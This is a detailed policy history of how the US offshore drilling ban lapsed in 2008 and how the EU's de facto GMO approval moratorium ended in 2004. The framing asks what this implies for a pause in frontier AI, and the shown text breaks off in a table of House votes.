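# How two moratoria ended under economic pressure: US offshore drilling in 2008, European GMO approvals in 2004, and what would press on a pause in frontier AI

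## The two moratoria and how each was kept in force

A moratorium suspends an activity for a time, with or without a fixed end date. From 1982 to 2008, the US Congress barred new oil and gas leasing off most of the American coast. That ban lapsed after a summer of record fuel prices. From October 1998 to May 2004, the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which in practice mostly meant crops such as maize and rapeseed and the food and animal feed made from them. The EU moratorium ended a year after the United States, Canada and Argentina began a trade dispute over it.

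Both have since served as examples of a moratorium that gave way under economic pressure, so they bear on whether governments could sustain an AI pause, meaning a halt to developing AI systems more capable than those that already exist. They are harder to interpret than they look, partly because the two moratoria worked so differently. Congress wrote the US moratorium into law and had to renew it every year, while the European one was not written into any law and lasted as long as enough ministers and officials declined to approve new GMOs.

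### Offshore drilling: a ban that Congress renewed every year

An American coastal state owns the seabed out to three nautical miles from its shore, or about nine off Texas and the Gulf coast of Florida. Beyond that line the federal government controls the seabed, out to at least 200 nautical miles. Vann (2018), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Development*, a legal guide for Congress, traces the federal powers over this outer continental shelf (OCS) to the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953. Under that act the Department of the Interior draws up a five-year programme of the areas it will offer, then auctions them by sealed bid at lease sales. The winning company pays its bid up front, then a yearly rent, then a royalty of at least 12.5 per cent on whatever it produces. Without a lease sale, no company can acquire the right to drill in a new area, even where the law permits drilling.

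Congress blocked lease sales through the Interior Department's spending law. For fiscal 1982 (the US fiscal year runs from October to September), it added a clause forbidding the department to spend money on leasing and related work in named waters, at first only those off California. The 1953 act was unchanged, but the department had no funds to hold an auction there. Such a clause, called an appropriations rider, expires with the spending law that carries it, so Congress had to renew the ban for each of the 27 fiscal years from 1982 to 2008.

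Congress changed the ban over time. Hagerty (2011), in *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, compiled the riders by year for the Congressional Research Service. The service divides the shelf into four regions (Alaska, the Pacific, the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic), and the number of regions the rider affected rose and fell from year to year in the 1980s. The table shows Hagerty's count beside acreage figures that Hagerty reprints from the US Energy Information Administration.

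| Year | Regions under the rider | Acres closed | Waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 | no figure | California |
| 1983 | 2 | 35 million | Central and Northern California, mid-Atlantic |
| 1984 | 3 | 54 million | California, North Atlantic, eastern Gulf of Mexico |
| 1985 | 2 | 45 million | California, North Atlantic |
| 1986–1988 | 1, then 2, then 1 | 8 million | North Atlantic |
| 1989 | 4 | 33 million | Northern California, North Atlantic, eastern Gulf |
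| 1990 | 4 | 84 million | California, North and mid-Atlantic, eastern Gulf, North Aleutian Basin (Alaska) |

The two sets of figures do not quite match, because Hagerty counts Alaska from fiscal 1989, while the acreage list has no Alaskan waters until 1990. Either way, the ban shrank by more than four-fifths between 1984 and 1986, then grew to its widest extent yet within four years. The rider did not routinely cover all four regions until fiscal 1989, and Congress still adjusted the boundaries after that. From fiscal 2004 it left out the North Aleutian Basin, at the request of Alaska's members of Congress. *Outer Continental Shelf* (Humphries 2008), another briefing for Congress, mentions reports that the oil industry was interested in the basin and that drilling might make up for a depressed fishing industry in Bristol Bay.

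The rider was also stricter in some areas than in others. According to Vann, the fiscal 1998 law barred leasing off California, Oregon, Washington and the North Atlantic states. In the mid-Atlantic, the South Atlantic and the North Aleutian Basin, it also barred preleasing, the preparatory work before a sale.

Most of the Gulf of Mexico stayed open throughout, and so did parts of Alaska. Between 2002 and 2007 the Interior Department held 16 lease sales, nine of them in the western and central Gulf. The department's 2006 inventory put known offshore reserves at 8.5 billion barrels of oil, with 82 per cent of them in the Gulf, no doubt partly because that was where companies had been drilling. It estimated that another 86 billion barrels were still undiscovered, only about half of them in the Gulf. So the moratorium spared the industry's main producing area and closed waters of uncertain value,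 which must have made it easier to keep in force.

Hagerty points out, though, that oil projects must be planned at least five years ahead, and that a ban Congress redrew every year disrupted them. Some companies already held leases in waters that Congress then closed, and several sued to make the government buy the leases back. The largest of the suits that Humphries describes concerned 36 undeveloped leases off California, which predated the rider and were held up by a long dispute over the state's right to review them. In 2005 a federal court found that the government had breached its contracts and ordered it to repay $1.1 billion, though the judge delayed a final judgment until other claims were resolved.

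In 1990 the ban gained a second legal basis. Section 12(a) of the 1953 act allows a president to withdraw parts of the shelf from leasing, and earlier presidents had used the power on small areas, such as a coral reef preserve off Key Largo in 1960. On 26 June 1990 President George H. W. Bush, under pressure from Florida and California among others, used it to close, until 2000, the waters that the rider already covered. In June 1998 President Bill Clinton extended the withdrawal to 2012. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, both the rider and the president's order blocked lease sales in places such as the waters off New Jersey, which would have stayed closed even if Congress had left out the rider one year.

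The rider lapsed unless a majority in Congress voted to renew it. The presidential withdrawal stayed in force for years without renewal, but a later president could undo it by memorandum, without a vote.

Coastal states and environmental groups wanted the ban because they feared that oil spills would damage beaches and tourism. Florida opposed drilling even in a part of the eastern Gulf that the moratorium did not cover. In the late 1990s and early 2000s the Interior Department planned a sale of 5.9 million acres there, with some tracts 17 miles from the Florida and Alabama coast. State officials and environmentalists objected so strongly that the department cut the sale to 1.47 million acres before holding the auction in December 2001. Supporters of drilling argued that the country needed more domestic oil and gas for energy security, but for 26 years they did not have the votes to end the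 ban.

On 14 July 2008 President George W. Bush lifted his father's withdrawal everywhere except in marine sanctuaries. The rider still had eleven weeks to run, and a separate 2006 law kept most of the eastern Gulf closed until 2022.

### GMO approvals: a ban that no law declared

The European moratorium on GMOs was a period in which the approval procedure remained law but produced no approvals. Following an application through the procedure shows how this could happen.

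The rules came from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which covered both field trials and commercial sale. For commercial sale, it created a single approval valid in every member state. Once a product was approved, no government could keep it out on grounds the directive covered, unless it invoked an emergency clause. Because an approval would apply in every country, each had a say beforehand.

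A company began by applying to the authorities of the country where it meant to sell the product first. It sent a technical dossier, an assessment of the risks to health and the environment, and a proposal for labelling. The national authority had 90 days to reject the application or send it with a favourable opinion to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Time the authority spent waiting for information it had requested from the company did not count towards the 90 days.

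The Commission passed the file to all the other governments, which had 60 days to object and give reasons. If none did, the first country gave its written consent and the product could go on sale across the EU. If a government objected and the countries could not settle the matter among themselves, the decision moved to the European level. According to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006), the Commission first had an EU scientific committee assess the product again. It then put a draft decision to a committee of officials from the member states, who voted with weighted votes. If a qualified majority agreed, the Commission adopted the decision. If not, the draft went to the Council of government ministers, which also needed a qualified majority to decide. If the Council did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt the draft itself. The file then went back to the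 first country, whose authority still had to sign the consent.

In 1999 the fifteen member states had 87 votes in total. A qualified majority required 62, so any group with 26 could block one. France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, which made 30. As long as these five governments acted together, they could prevent both the committee and the Council from approving a product. Belgium and Austria, which had nine votes between them, joined later, according to a Reuters chronology reprinted in GM Watch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004).

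But a blocking minority could not stop an approval under the directive, because a deadlock passed the decision to the Commission. The moratorium could therefore hold only if the Commission was slow, or at least did not insist on approval. In 1999 the Commission had its own reasons to hesitate. The Independent reported that June that the Commission had put new applications on hold after research suggested that a GMO might endanger a species of butterfly. The trade panel that later examined the moratorium found that the five governments "and/or" the Commission had prevented approvals by what they did or failed to do, according to the summary published by InforMEA, an environmental law portal.

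Wüger describes how the applications stalled. Governments asked companies for more information, received it, and asked again. Many companies agreed to meet parts of a stricter directive before it took effect. When it did, in October 2002, they had to update their applications and have them assessed again. A few products passed every European stage, but the national authority responsible for the final signature withheld it. The directive set deadlines for individual steps but not for the whole procedure. A 1997 regulation had set up a similar procedure for foods, including products such as flour from modified maize, and it led to no approvals either.

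The last approvals under the directive came in October 1998, for two varieties of carnation. By then 18 GMOs had been approved for commercial release, and those approvals remained in force.

The drift toward a halt in GMO approvals became declared policy on the night of 24 June 1999, when the EU's environment ministers met in Luxembourg to agree on a revision of the directive. France wanted them to adopt a formal moratorium as well. Britain said this would be illegal, and the ministers rejected it in a session that lasted 20 hours, according to The Independent. A week later the British environment minister, Michael Meacher, told the UK Parliament in a written answer (1999) that the Council's lawyers had confirmed that ministers could not suspend the application of a directive in force, and that the Commission had agreed.

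So the governments issued declarations instead. The English wording is in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a paper from the files of the Danish parliament. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg called on the Commission to submit full draft rules on the labelling and traceability (the ability to follow a GMO through the supply chain) of GMOs and products derived from them. Until the EU adopted such rules, the five would take steps "to have any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended". They said the EU needed a tighter and more transparent framework, above all for assessing risks to European ecosystems, and needed to restore the confidence of the public and the market.

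Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed a softer text. They said they would take "a thoroughly precautionary approach" and authorise no GMO until it had been shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. They would also start applying the principles of the revised directive at once, as far as the law allowed. Read strictly, their demand for proof could be harder to satisfy than the five governments' demand for new rules, because new rules could eventually be completed. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

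Everyone present seems to have understood that new approvals would stop. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) records that Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, told reporters it would be "a de facto moratorium", though legally they could not call it that. Even before the vote, a Commission spokesman said the aim was to state that "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". The Commission then took a firmer line in public. BioWorld reported that it answered the French declaration by saying it had "a clear legal obligation" to continue the directive's procedures, with more than a dozen applications still waiting. The Commission continued to process these applications but did not complete any of them.

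The five governments had set a condition for lifting the suspension, but it changed over time. In June 2000 the French environment minister, Dominique Voynet, said that the five also wanted a liability scheme in place before any new approval, according to a timeline by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). A month later EU ministers said that they would support the moratorium at least until the Commission had presented its labelling and tracing proposals. The Commission presented them in July 2001, but the suspension continued. The revised directive came in 2001, and the laws on labelling, tracing, and food and feed came in 2003.

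The moratorium was never announced in writing, so people disagreed about when it began and even whether it existed. The US government dated it from the last approvals, in October 1998. The EU denied that there was a moratorium, but a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which rules on trade disputes between its members, found a general de facto moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 (WTO 2006). The ambiguity helped European governments because they had no statute to defend in court and no expiry date to debate.

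Public opinion drove the call for a moratorium as much as scientific concerns did. Europe had been through several food scares, and consumers doubted both the products and the people vouching for them. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, a 2009 analysis of the trade dispute, describe the moratorium as a political decision to hold back approvals until a more rigorous system was in place. They attribute the strength of feeling to ethical views about food, scepticism towards science, and distrust of an industry that held much of the evidence about its products' risks. The science was also unsettled. The butterfly study was the best-known worry that summer, and the long-term effects on European ecosystems were an open question. American officials never accepted these doubts. In USTR's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006), they maintained that the products were safe and that the EU's own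 scientific committees had said so about many of them. Howse and Horn are more sympathetic to the doubters on at least some of the products, but they do not claim that the science as a whole favoured a ban.

Six countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) also used the directive's emergency clause to ban particular GMOs that the EU had already approved. The Commission and its scientists reviewed these bans and found none justified. The countries kept the bans anyway, and the Commission did not take them to court.

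### How economic pressure reaches a moratorium

Economic pressure is said to have ended both the drilling ban and the GMO ban, but the term means something different in each case. The two kinds of pressure can be distinguished by who would suffer and who would have to do something about it.

Voters feel some costs directly. Drivers, for example, see fuel prices several times a week and know whom they intend to punish for them at the next election. Such costs can put pressure on a moratorium that didn't cause them, because a politician only has to think that voters will blame the ban. In July 2008 Humphries wrote that nobody could be sure how much oil the closed waters would yield in the short term or how it would affect the price. By then President Bush and Senator John McCain were both calling on Congress to open the waters.

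Foreign governments can threaten trade penalties. The US complained that the European moratorium shut out most American maize, and a country that loses a WTO case and does not comply can face retaliatory tariffs on its exports. The tariffs can hit industries with no interest in GMOs, such as cheese or steel, whose producers would then lobby their ministers. European shoppers would not notice this pressure, which works on trade officials and exporters and gives governments time to negotiate, comply in part, or decide that the tariffs are worth paying. British officials were already warning of trade objections before the ministers had finished meeting in June 1999.

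A moratorium can also come under pressure because rivals can take the gain that the country gives up. Hagerty records this argument from the American debate of 2008, when supporters of drilling said that other coastal countries were opening their waters and that the United States should not fall behind in an international race. The argument doesn't require a threat or higher prices for voters. It depends on other countries staying out of the moratorium and on the gain being unavailable later. The second condition is doubtful for oil, since oil left in the seabed is still there if the country changes its mind. The argument is stronger where the first to arrive keeps the advantage.

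People disagree about whether any of these kinds of pressure ended the two moratoria, and the dates are not enough to settle the question. The rider would have lapsed on 30 September 2008 unless Congress voted to renew it, whatever the price of petrol. European approvals resumed in May 2004, a year after the American complaint but also a few weeks after the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had demanded in 1999 began to apply.

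## The case that high fuel prices ended the drilling ban

In the weeks after the drilling ban lapsed, people on both sides of the long fight over it largely agreed that high gas prices had ended it. Athan Manuel of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told the environmental news site Grist that "the whole country went crazy when gas hit $4 a gallon". Richard Charter, a lobbyist for the Defenders of Wildlife Action Fund and a long-time opponent of offshore drilling, thought no lobbying tool was as powerful as the spinning dial on a gas pump. Denise McCourt of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, said that people "were listening this summer when they saw gas prices going higher". Lee Fuller of the Independent Petroleum Association of America also put the price first, but he mentioned national security too, saying that Americans were sending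 money to countries that did not support them.

On this account, high gasoline prices ended the ban by breaking up the coalition that had sustained it. Republicans from coastal states such as Florida and California had voted for the ban alongside Democrats, and Charter said it could not have lasted so long without them. When gasoline reached $4 a gallon, voters demanded that Congress do something, Republican leaders found an issue they could run on in an election year, and Democrats became nervous about defending the ban. The ban's legal form hardly mattered, on this account, because no form would have survived once its supporters deserted it.

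Opponents' agreement on this explanation is decent evidence for it, though both sides had reasons to favor it. Representative George Miller, a California Democrat, had accused environmental groups of being "entirely absent" from the summer's debate, and blaming a price shock made the defeat look less like their fault. Oil lobbyists preferred to credit the public rather than their own spending. The claim needs to be checked against fuel prices, the timing of politicians' moves, and voter polls.

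### Gasoline prices and the politicians who moved

Regular gasoline cost $2.96 a gallon in mid-February 2008. By 16 June it had risen for twelve weeks in a row, and on 7 July it reached $4.11, the highest price the Energy Department had recorded. June 2008 was also the most expensive month after adjusting for inflation, according to *What was the highest U.S. average retail price of regular gasoline?* (2012), by the department's Energy Information Administration (EIA). The table gives the average price from the department's weekly survey. Trade and financial news reports on the survey include Automotive Fleet's *U.S. Average Gasoline Price Climbs Higher* (2008), Moeller's *U.S. Gasoline Price Held at $4.11 per Gallon* (2008), and Haver Analytics' *U.S. Gasoline Prices Down Last Week* (2008).

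| 2008 | Dollars per gallon | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | 2.96 | Lowest price since October | Automotive Fleet |
| Mid-April | 3.39 | A record at the time | Automotive Fleet |
| Early May | 3.61 | Another record | Automotive Fleet |
| 9 June | 4.04 | First week above $4 | Automotive Fleet |
| 16 June | 4.08 | McCain calls for an end to the federal ban | Automotive Fleet |
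| 7 July | 4.11 | The peak | Automotive Fleet |
| 14 July | 4.11 | Bush lifts the presidential withdrawal | Moeller |
| 28 July | 3.96 | Back below $4 | Automotive Fleet |
| 8 September | 3.65 | Ninth weekly fall in a row | Automotive Fleet |
| 15 September | 3.85 | Rebound after Hurricane Ike | Haver Analytics |
| 29 September | 3.63 | The day before the rider expires | Haver Analytics |
| October | 2.66 | Lowest price since March 2007 | Haver Analytics |
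| Mid-November | 2.07 | Half the July peak | Haver Analytics |

On 16 June, a week after the price of gasoline first passed $4, John McCain, the presumptive Republican nominee for president, told reporters in Arlington, Virginia, that he would call for lifting the federal moratorium in states that chose to permit exploration. He thought this would be "very helpful in the short term", according to the campaign release *John McCain On Energy Security* (2008). In a speech the next day, *Remarks in Houston, Texas* (2008), he argued that with gasoline above four dollars many people could not wait for "the far-off plans of futurists and politicians". Jackson pointed out that week, in *McCain supports lifting drilling ban*, that the move was risky because offshore drilling was a sensitive subject in Florida, a state McCain needed to win.

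Accounts differ on how far McCain had moved. Grist described a plain reversal. *McCain's cheerleading for drilling is new*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Farley and Holan 2008), reviewed his record and rated the change a "Half Flip". Two California newspapers had reported in 1999 that he supported the moratorium, but from 2000 onwards he mostly said that states should decide. He voted in 2003 to call off a survey of offshore deposits, and in 2006 for a bill that opened 8.3 million acres of the eastern Gulf of Mexico. In June 2008 he began urging states to drill and proposed "tangible financial rewards" for those that did (Bentley, *McCain Asks To Lift Offshore Drilling Bans*). He still opposed drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, despite the price of gasoline. The price seems to have changed how hard he pushed for offshore drilling more than what he believed about it.

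In the week of McCain's speech, President George W. Bush asked Congress to drop the rider and promised to lift his father's withdrawal once it had. Congress did not act, and on 14 July he lifted the withdrawal anyway. In *Remarks on Energy* (2008), given in the White House Rose Garden, he began with commuters and families "feeling the squeeze of rising prices at the pump" and blamed the Democrats in Congress for it. In an Associated Press report, *Bush lifts offshore oil-drilling ban*, Feller (2008) described the aim as turning public frustration over gasoline prices into political leverage.

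Ben Lieberman of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted the ban gone, attributed Bush's decision to lift the withdrawal to fuel prices. Bush had left it in place for seven years, and "skyrocketing gasoline prices changed that", Lieberman (2008) wrote in *Congressional Moratorium on Offshore Drilling in the Outer Continental Shelf*. But Bush's own memorandum refers to an earlier modification of the withdrawal in January 2007, a year in which gasoline averaged $2.80, and he had been asking Congress for more domestic oil production for years. So he already wanted more drilling, and the price spike made others more willing to listen.

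Senator Elizabeth Dole, a North Carolina Republican, opposed McCain's proposal when he made it but changed her position before the end of June, according to Weisbrot and Szembrot's *Oil Drilling in Environmentally Sensitive Areas* (2008). They add that Democrats trying to unseat Republicans in close races were also feeling pressure to support drilling. Barack Obama, the Democratic candidate for president, resisted supporting offshore drilling for most of the summer, but in August he said he would be "willing to consider" it if it helped to pass a broader energy bill.

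### What voters told the pollsters

A majority of Americans supported drilling before McCain or Bush spoke. Gallup interviewed 1,013 adults between 19 and 21 May, when gasoline was still below $4 a gallon, and 57 per cent approved of drilling in coastal and wilderness areas that were then off limits. Support was 80 per cent among Republicans, 56 per cent among independents and 39 per cent among Democrats. Gallup warned in *Majority of Americans Support Drilling in Off-Limits Areas* that it had never put the question this way before and so could not tell whether the price had changed anyone's mind.

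Pew Research Center's *As Gas Prices Pinch, Support for Energy Exploration Rises* (2008) reports a survey of 2,004 adults, conducted from 18 to 29 June, that repeated a question from February about which of two options should be the more important priority for US energy policy. The share choosing expanded exploration, mining and drilling, and new power plants rose from 35 per cent in February to 47 per cent in June. The share choosing more conservation, with more regulation of energy use and prices, fell from 55 to 45 per cent. Conservation had always come out ahead in earlier surveys going back to 2001.

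The shift came mostly from groups that had put conservation first. The share choosing exploration rose from 26 to 51 per cent among adults under 30 and from 22 to 45 per cent among liberals. It rose by 18 points among women, 19 among independents and 16 among Democrats. By late June, 46 per cent of Democrats chose exploration, about level with 43 per cent of Republicans. Democratic leaders in Congress opposed lifting the ban, so these voters were not following their party, and the price of fuel is the obvious alternative explanation. Support for drilling in the Arctic refuge rose from 42 to 50 per cent, but it rose by 12 points among Republicans and only five among Democrats, which looks more like voters taking their cue from politicians.

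Pew began interviewing the day after McCain's Houston speech. Between February and late June, fuel prices rose by more than a third, but the Republican campaign for drilling also began, so one survey at the end of that period cannot separate their effects.

Environmentalists also objected to the wording of the question. In *The Problem with the Pew Poll*, Sheryl Canter (2008), an editorial manager at the Environmental Defense Fund, argued that it forced people to choose between drilling and conservation when a country could pursue both, or neither. She wrote that the results would have been quite different had the choice been between drilling for oil and getting electric cars on the road. She has a point about the level of support. The exploration option also bundled drilling with new power plants, so 47 per cent is not the share of Americans who wanted offshore drilling. But Pew used the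 same wording in both months, so the wording cannot easily account for a swing of 12 points.

A July poll came close to testing Canter's idea. Belden Russonello & Stewart, a Washington research firm, interviewed 821 adults between 16 and 20 July, just after Bush lifted the withdrawal. Asked whether government should give priority to new energy technology, including renewable fuels and more efficient cars, or to more exploration and drilling, 76 per cent chose technology and 19 per cent drilling. *Americans Don't Believe Bush, Industry Claims on Gas Prices, Poll Shows* (2008), the press release, presents this as a rejection of drilling. The Wilderness Society, a conservation group, called the survey "our poll" in a comment beneath one copy of the release. But when the same respondents were asked a plainer question, whether to open protected public lands and offshore areas, 53 per cent were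 in favour and 41 per cent against.

Most Americans preferred cleaner technology when they had to choose, but a small majority would also have allowed drilling, and the same people could hold both views. The question about drilling alone probably mattered more to the rider's fate, because a politician who voted to keep the ban could expect an opponent to attack that vote without mentioning fuel-efficient cars.

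### Whether support for drilling follows the price

The 2008 surveys cover a few months. *Public Attitudes Toward Oil and Gas Drilling Among Californians* (2005), which Smith, Carlisle and Michaud, political researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote for the Interior Department's leasing agency, covers a longer period. Between 1977 and 2002, pollsters asked Californians about a dozen times whether oil companies should be allowed to drill more wells in the state's tidelands. Support peaked at 57 per cent in 1980, during the second oil crisis, and drifted down through the 1980s as gasoline became cheaper. In 1998, with gasoline at a historic low of $1.03 a gallon, support was only 20 per cent. Prices then jumped, and by May 2001 support had reached 45 per cent. In 2002 prices fell and support dropped to 33 per cent. The one large exception came in 1989, a few months after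 the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, when support fell much further than the price did.

Smith and colleagues compared the 1998 and 2001 surveys to see who had shifted. In 1998 support for drilling did not vary with income. By 2001 it had risen by 38 points among people earning less than $20,000 a year, against 18 to 24 points in the other income groups. It also rose faster among young people, who drive to work far more than older people do. Party mattered at least as much. Support went from 30 to 72 per cent among strong Republicans and from 13 to 21 per cent among strong Democrats. Smith and colleagues attributed the partisan difference to the 2000 election, in which Bush campaigned for drilling in the Arctic refuge and the Democrat, Al Gore, denounced the idea.

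This record shows that opinion and price moved together through several rises and falls over 25 years, but it cannot prove that price caused the changes in opinion. Smith and colleagues did not run a regression on the surveys because they came at irregular intervals, although they mention earlier work by Smith on national polls in which the gasoline price predicted support well. Each survey also reached different people, so the record cannot show whether any individual changed his or her mind. And the question concerned state waters, within three miles of the beach, not the federal waters that the rider closed.

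The California record also complicates the price explanation. Majorities of Californians favoured more drilling from 1979 to 1981, but Congress still closed federal waters off California for fiscal 1982. In 2001, support was at 45 per cent after a sharp price rise, and Congress renewed the rider as usual. High prices raised support for drilling both times, but a majority in Congress still backed the moratorium.

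Mukherjee and Rahman (2016), in *To drill or not to drill?*, pooled ten national surveys whose answers ranged in order from strong opposition to strong support. They estimated how each characteristic of a respondent changed the probability of each answer, with the other characteristics held fixed. Older people, richer people, Republicans and residents of oil-rich states were more likely to be strongly in favour. Women, Democrats, more educated people and people who worried about the environment were less likely to be. Beliefs about the environmental consequences of drilling had the largest effect. The surveys date from 2009 to 2012, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Offshore drilling and U.S. public opinion* (2016), so they all come after the ban had lapsed. They cover the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which lowered support only for a time.

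This design is good for identifying who supports drilling, but it doesn't show well how the same public reacts when gasoline goes from $3 to $4. Its finding on income seems to conflict with the California study, where the poorest moved most towards drilling, but both may be right because the California study measures the response to a price shock rather than opinion in ordinary times. Together, the two studies suggest that opinion on drilling is fairly stable and rests on party and beliefs about the environment, though a summer of high gasoline prices can shift it by ten or twenty points, and it can return when prices fall.

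### A remedy that would not have lowered prices

If gasoline prices turned people towards drilling, they were supporting something that could not have helped them for years. EIA had published the official projection before the debate began. *Impacts of Increased Access to Oil and Natural Gas Resources* (2007) compared two scenarios for the period to 2030. In the reference case, Congress and the president kept renewing the restrictions. In the access case, the restrictions ended in 2012, and companies could then lease areas in the Pacific, the Atlantic and the eastern Gulf.

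The access case favored drilling in some ways. The EIA assumed that companies would develop the new areas about as fast as they had developed similar waters elsewhere, and that state governments would put no lasting obstacles in the way. With the new areas open, the undiscovered oil that companies could recover off the lower 48 states (the US without Alaska and Hawaii) rose from 41 billion to 59 billion barrels. But leasing could not start before 2012, and the EIA did not expect production before 2017 because companies must explore, plan and build before they can pump. Fields in the Pacific and Atlantic also tend to be smaller than those in the Gulf, and many would not have been worth developing at the prices the agency assumed.

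The EIA therefore projected only a small rise in output. From 2012 to 2030, the United States would produce 1.6 per cent more crude oil than in the reference case. In 2030 it would produce 3 per cent more, or roughly 160,000 extra barrels a day, for a total of 5.6 million. Weisbrot and Szembrot, using the EIA's rounded offshore figures, put the addition at about 200,000 barrels a day, or some 0.2 per cent of world production. Oil trades on a world market, where an addition of that size matters little, and the EIA expected the effect on the average price to be "insignificant". The effect on natural gas was larger, with offshore production 18 per cent higher in 2030, but natural gas was not the source of voters' anger.

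The EIA made its projection before the price spike, and higher prices would have made more of the small fields worth drilling. Lifting the ban in 2008 rather than 2012 would also have brought the first oil sooner. But neither change would have helped drivers in 2008 or 2009. The White House's *Allowing Offshore Exploration to Help Address Rising Fuel Costs* (2008), the fact sheet issued with Bush's announcement, conceded that the proposals would "take years to have their full impact". According to Grist, even the API accepted that new offshore drilling would not lower prices for at least a decade.

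Supporters emphasized the size of the resource. Bush said the closed waters could eventually yield the equivalent of nearly ten years of US oil production. By McCain's figures in Houston, though, Americans produced five million barrels a day and used 20 million, so the same oil would have covered about two and a half years of consumption. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, called the plan "a hoax" in *Pelosi Statement on President Bush Lifting the Executive Ban on Offshore Drilling* (2008). She asked for the release of some of the government's own oil, which would have a quicker effect.

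Manuel argued that the idea still won support because people wanted Congress to act, "whether it was the right solution or not", and drilling was an action anybody could picture. Many supporters also seem to have had reasons other than the price. In the Belden Russonello & Stewart poll, 54 per cent doubted that more drilling would lower gasoline prices and 53 per cent wanted to open the closed areas, so at least 7 per cent of those polled held both views. McCain offered several such reasons in Houston, including the trade deficit and the oil money flowing to Iran.

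Others did believe that drilling would help. In a CNN poll published on 30 July, which Weisbrot and Szembrot cite, 51 per cent said that federal laws against drilling offshore or in wilderness areas were a "major cause" of the recent rise in gasoline prices. Someone must have persuaded these respondents to blame the laws, which had been in place for a quarter of a century and could hardly explain why gasoline cost nearly a third more in early June than it had a year before.

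The oil industry spent $289.6 million on political contributions, lobbying and paid media in the first half of 2008, according to the Public Campaign Action Fund, a campaign finance watchdog whose figures Grist reports. That total covers all the industry's political interests, from taxes to climate bills, so it overstates the effort on offshore drilling. American Solutions for Winning the Future, a group led by the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, had spent $15.6 million by the autumn, mostly to promote its slogan "drill here, drill now". McCourt said the API had increased its advertising partly because high prices meant more people were paying attention. If she was right, the money and the price aren't rival explanations, because the industry had campaigned against the moratorium for years and found a mass audience only when gasoline became expensive.

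Weisbrot and Szembrot, of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, blamed television as well. They read transcripts of CNN, Fox News and the biggest network news programmes broadcast from 16 June to 9 August. Of the 267 programmes that mentioned the drilling proposal, only one, on CNN, cited the EIA's projection. Another 24 gave similar information from other sources, often Obama or another partisan. In the remaining 91 per cent, nobody disputed the claim that drilling would lower prices. Weisbrot and Szembrot concluded there could be "little doubt" that the coverage had affected public opinion.

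Conservative critics saw the same coverage as hostile to drilling. Brent Baker of the Media Research Center, which monitors the press for liberal bias, counted the speakers on the evening news of 18 June. ABC and NBC gave both sides equal time, while CBS ran four clips of opponents or doubters and two of supporters, according to NewsBusters' *Media Try to Cool Down Oil Drilling Fever*. One evening is a much smaller sample than Weisbrot and Szembrot's eight weeks of transcripts, and a programme can give opponents plenty of time without mentioning the official forecast. Neither count measured whether viewers changed their minds. Gallup had found 57 per cent in favour of drilling in May, almost a month before the first broadcast Weisbrot and Szembrot examined, so television cannot have created that majority, though it may well have helped sustain it.

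### The falling price in September

The price explanation has a problem with timing. Gasoline prices peaked on 7 July, and the rider expired twelve weeks later, on 30 September. By then the average price had fallen to $3.63, about 12 per cent below the peak. Crude oil had fallen further, from a high of $145.66 a barrel in July to about $96. If voters punish politicians for current gasoline prices, the pressure on Congress was easing through August and most of September.

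But drivers may not have felt much relief. At $3.63, gasoline still cost 30 per cent more than a year earlier and would have set a record in the first days of May. Hurricane Ike had also pushed it back up to $3.85 two weeks before the deadline. And politicians had taken positions over the summer that they could not easily drop. McCain was running for president on drilling, and Bush had threatened to veto any bill that kept protections for the coast.

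The fall in prices after the deadline is harder to reconcile with the view that prices alone were decisive. Gasoline fell to $2.66 before the end of October and $2.07 by mid-November. At the end of December, the average for all grades was $1.67, according to the EIA's *Weekly Retail Gasoline and Diesel Prices*. If the rider had run to the end of the calendar year instead of the fiscal year, Congress would have decided on it after the election, with gasoline at less than half its July price. In California, support for drilling had dropped 12 points within about a year when prices fell in 2002.

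High prices explain Bush's decision better than Congress's. The presidential withdrawal was not due to expire until 2012, so no deadline forced him to act. He lifted it in the week after gasoline reached its record price, and gave the price as his reason. If he had left it in place, the waters it covered would have stayed closed on 1 October even without the rider.

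## The case that yearly renewal and the politics of autumn 2008 ended the drilling ban

Keeping the congressional ban beyond 30 September 2008 required majorities in the House and Senate and the signature of President Bush, who had threatened a veto. This suggests a second explanation, that high prices could end the ban because its opponents did not have to repeal anything and its supporters, by the autumn, had an election and a banking crisis to worry about.

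The yearly deadline cannot fully explain why the ban ended. Congress had renewed the rider 26 times after first passing it, and Bush signed seven of those renewals, for fiscal 2002 to 2008, according to Hagerty's list of the spending laws. Something else must have changed by 2008, and the House votes show that part of the change came before gasoline reached $4.

### The House votes from 2005 to 2007

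The rider came to the House floor in the Interior Department's yearly spending bill, where its opponents could try to amend it. John Peterson, a Pennsylvania Republican, led several attempts to exempt natural gas. He argued that companies could explore for gas without risking an oil spill, but the ban's defenders disputed this.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress on their votes, records the first attempt in its scorecard (League of Conservation Voters, 2005). Its *Offshore Drilling* (2006) covers the next year's two votes, and the Congressional Record (2007) gives the official tally for 2007.

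| Date | Question before the House | Votes to keep the ban | Votes to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2005 | Exempt natural gas | 262 | 157 |
| 18 May 2006 | Remove a natural gas exemption already in the bill | 217 | 203 |
| 29 June 2006 | Let states permit drilling close to their coasts | 187 | 232 |
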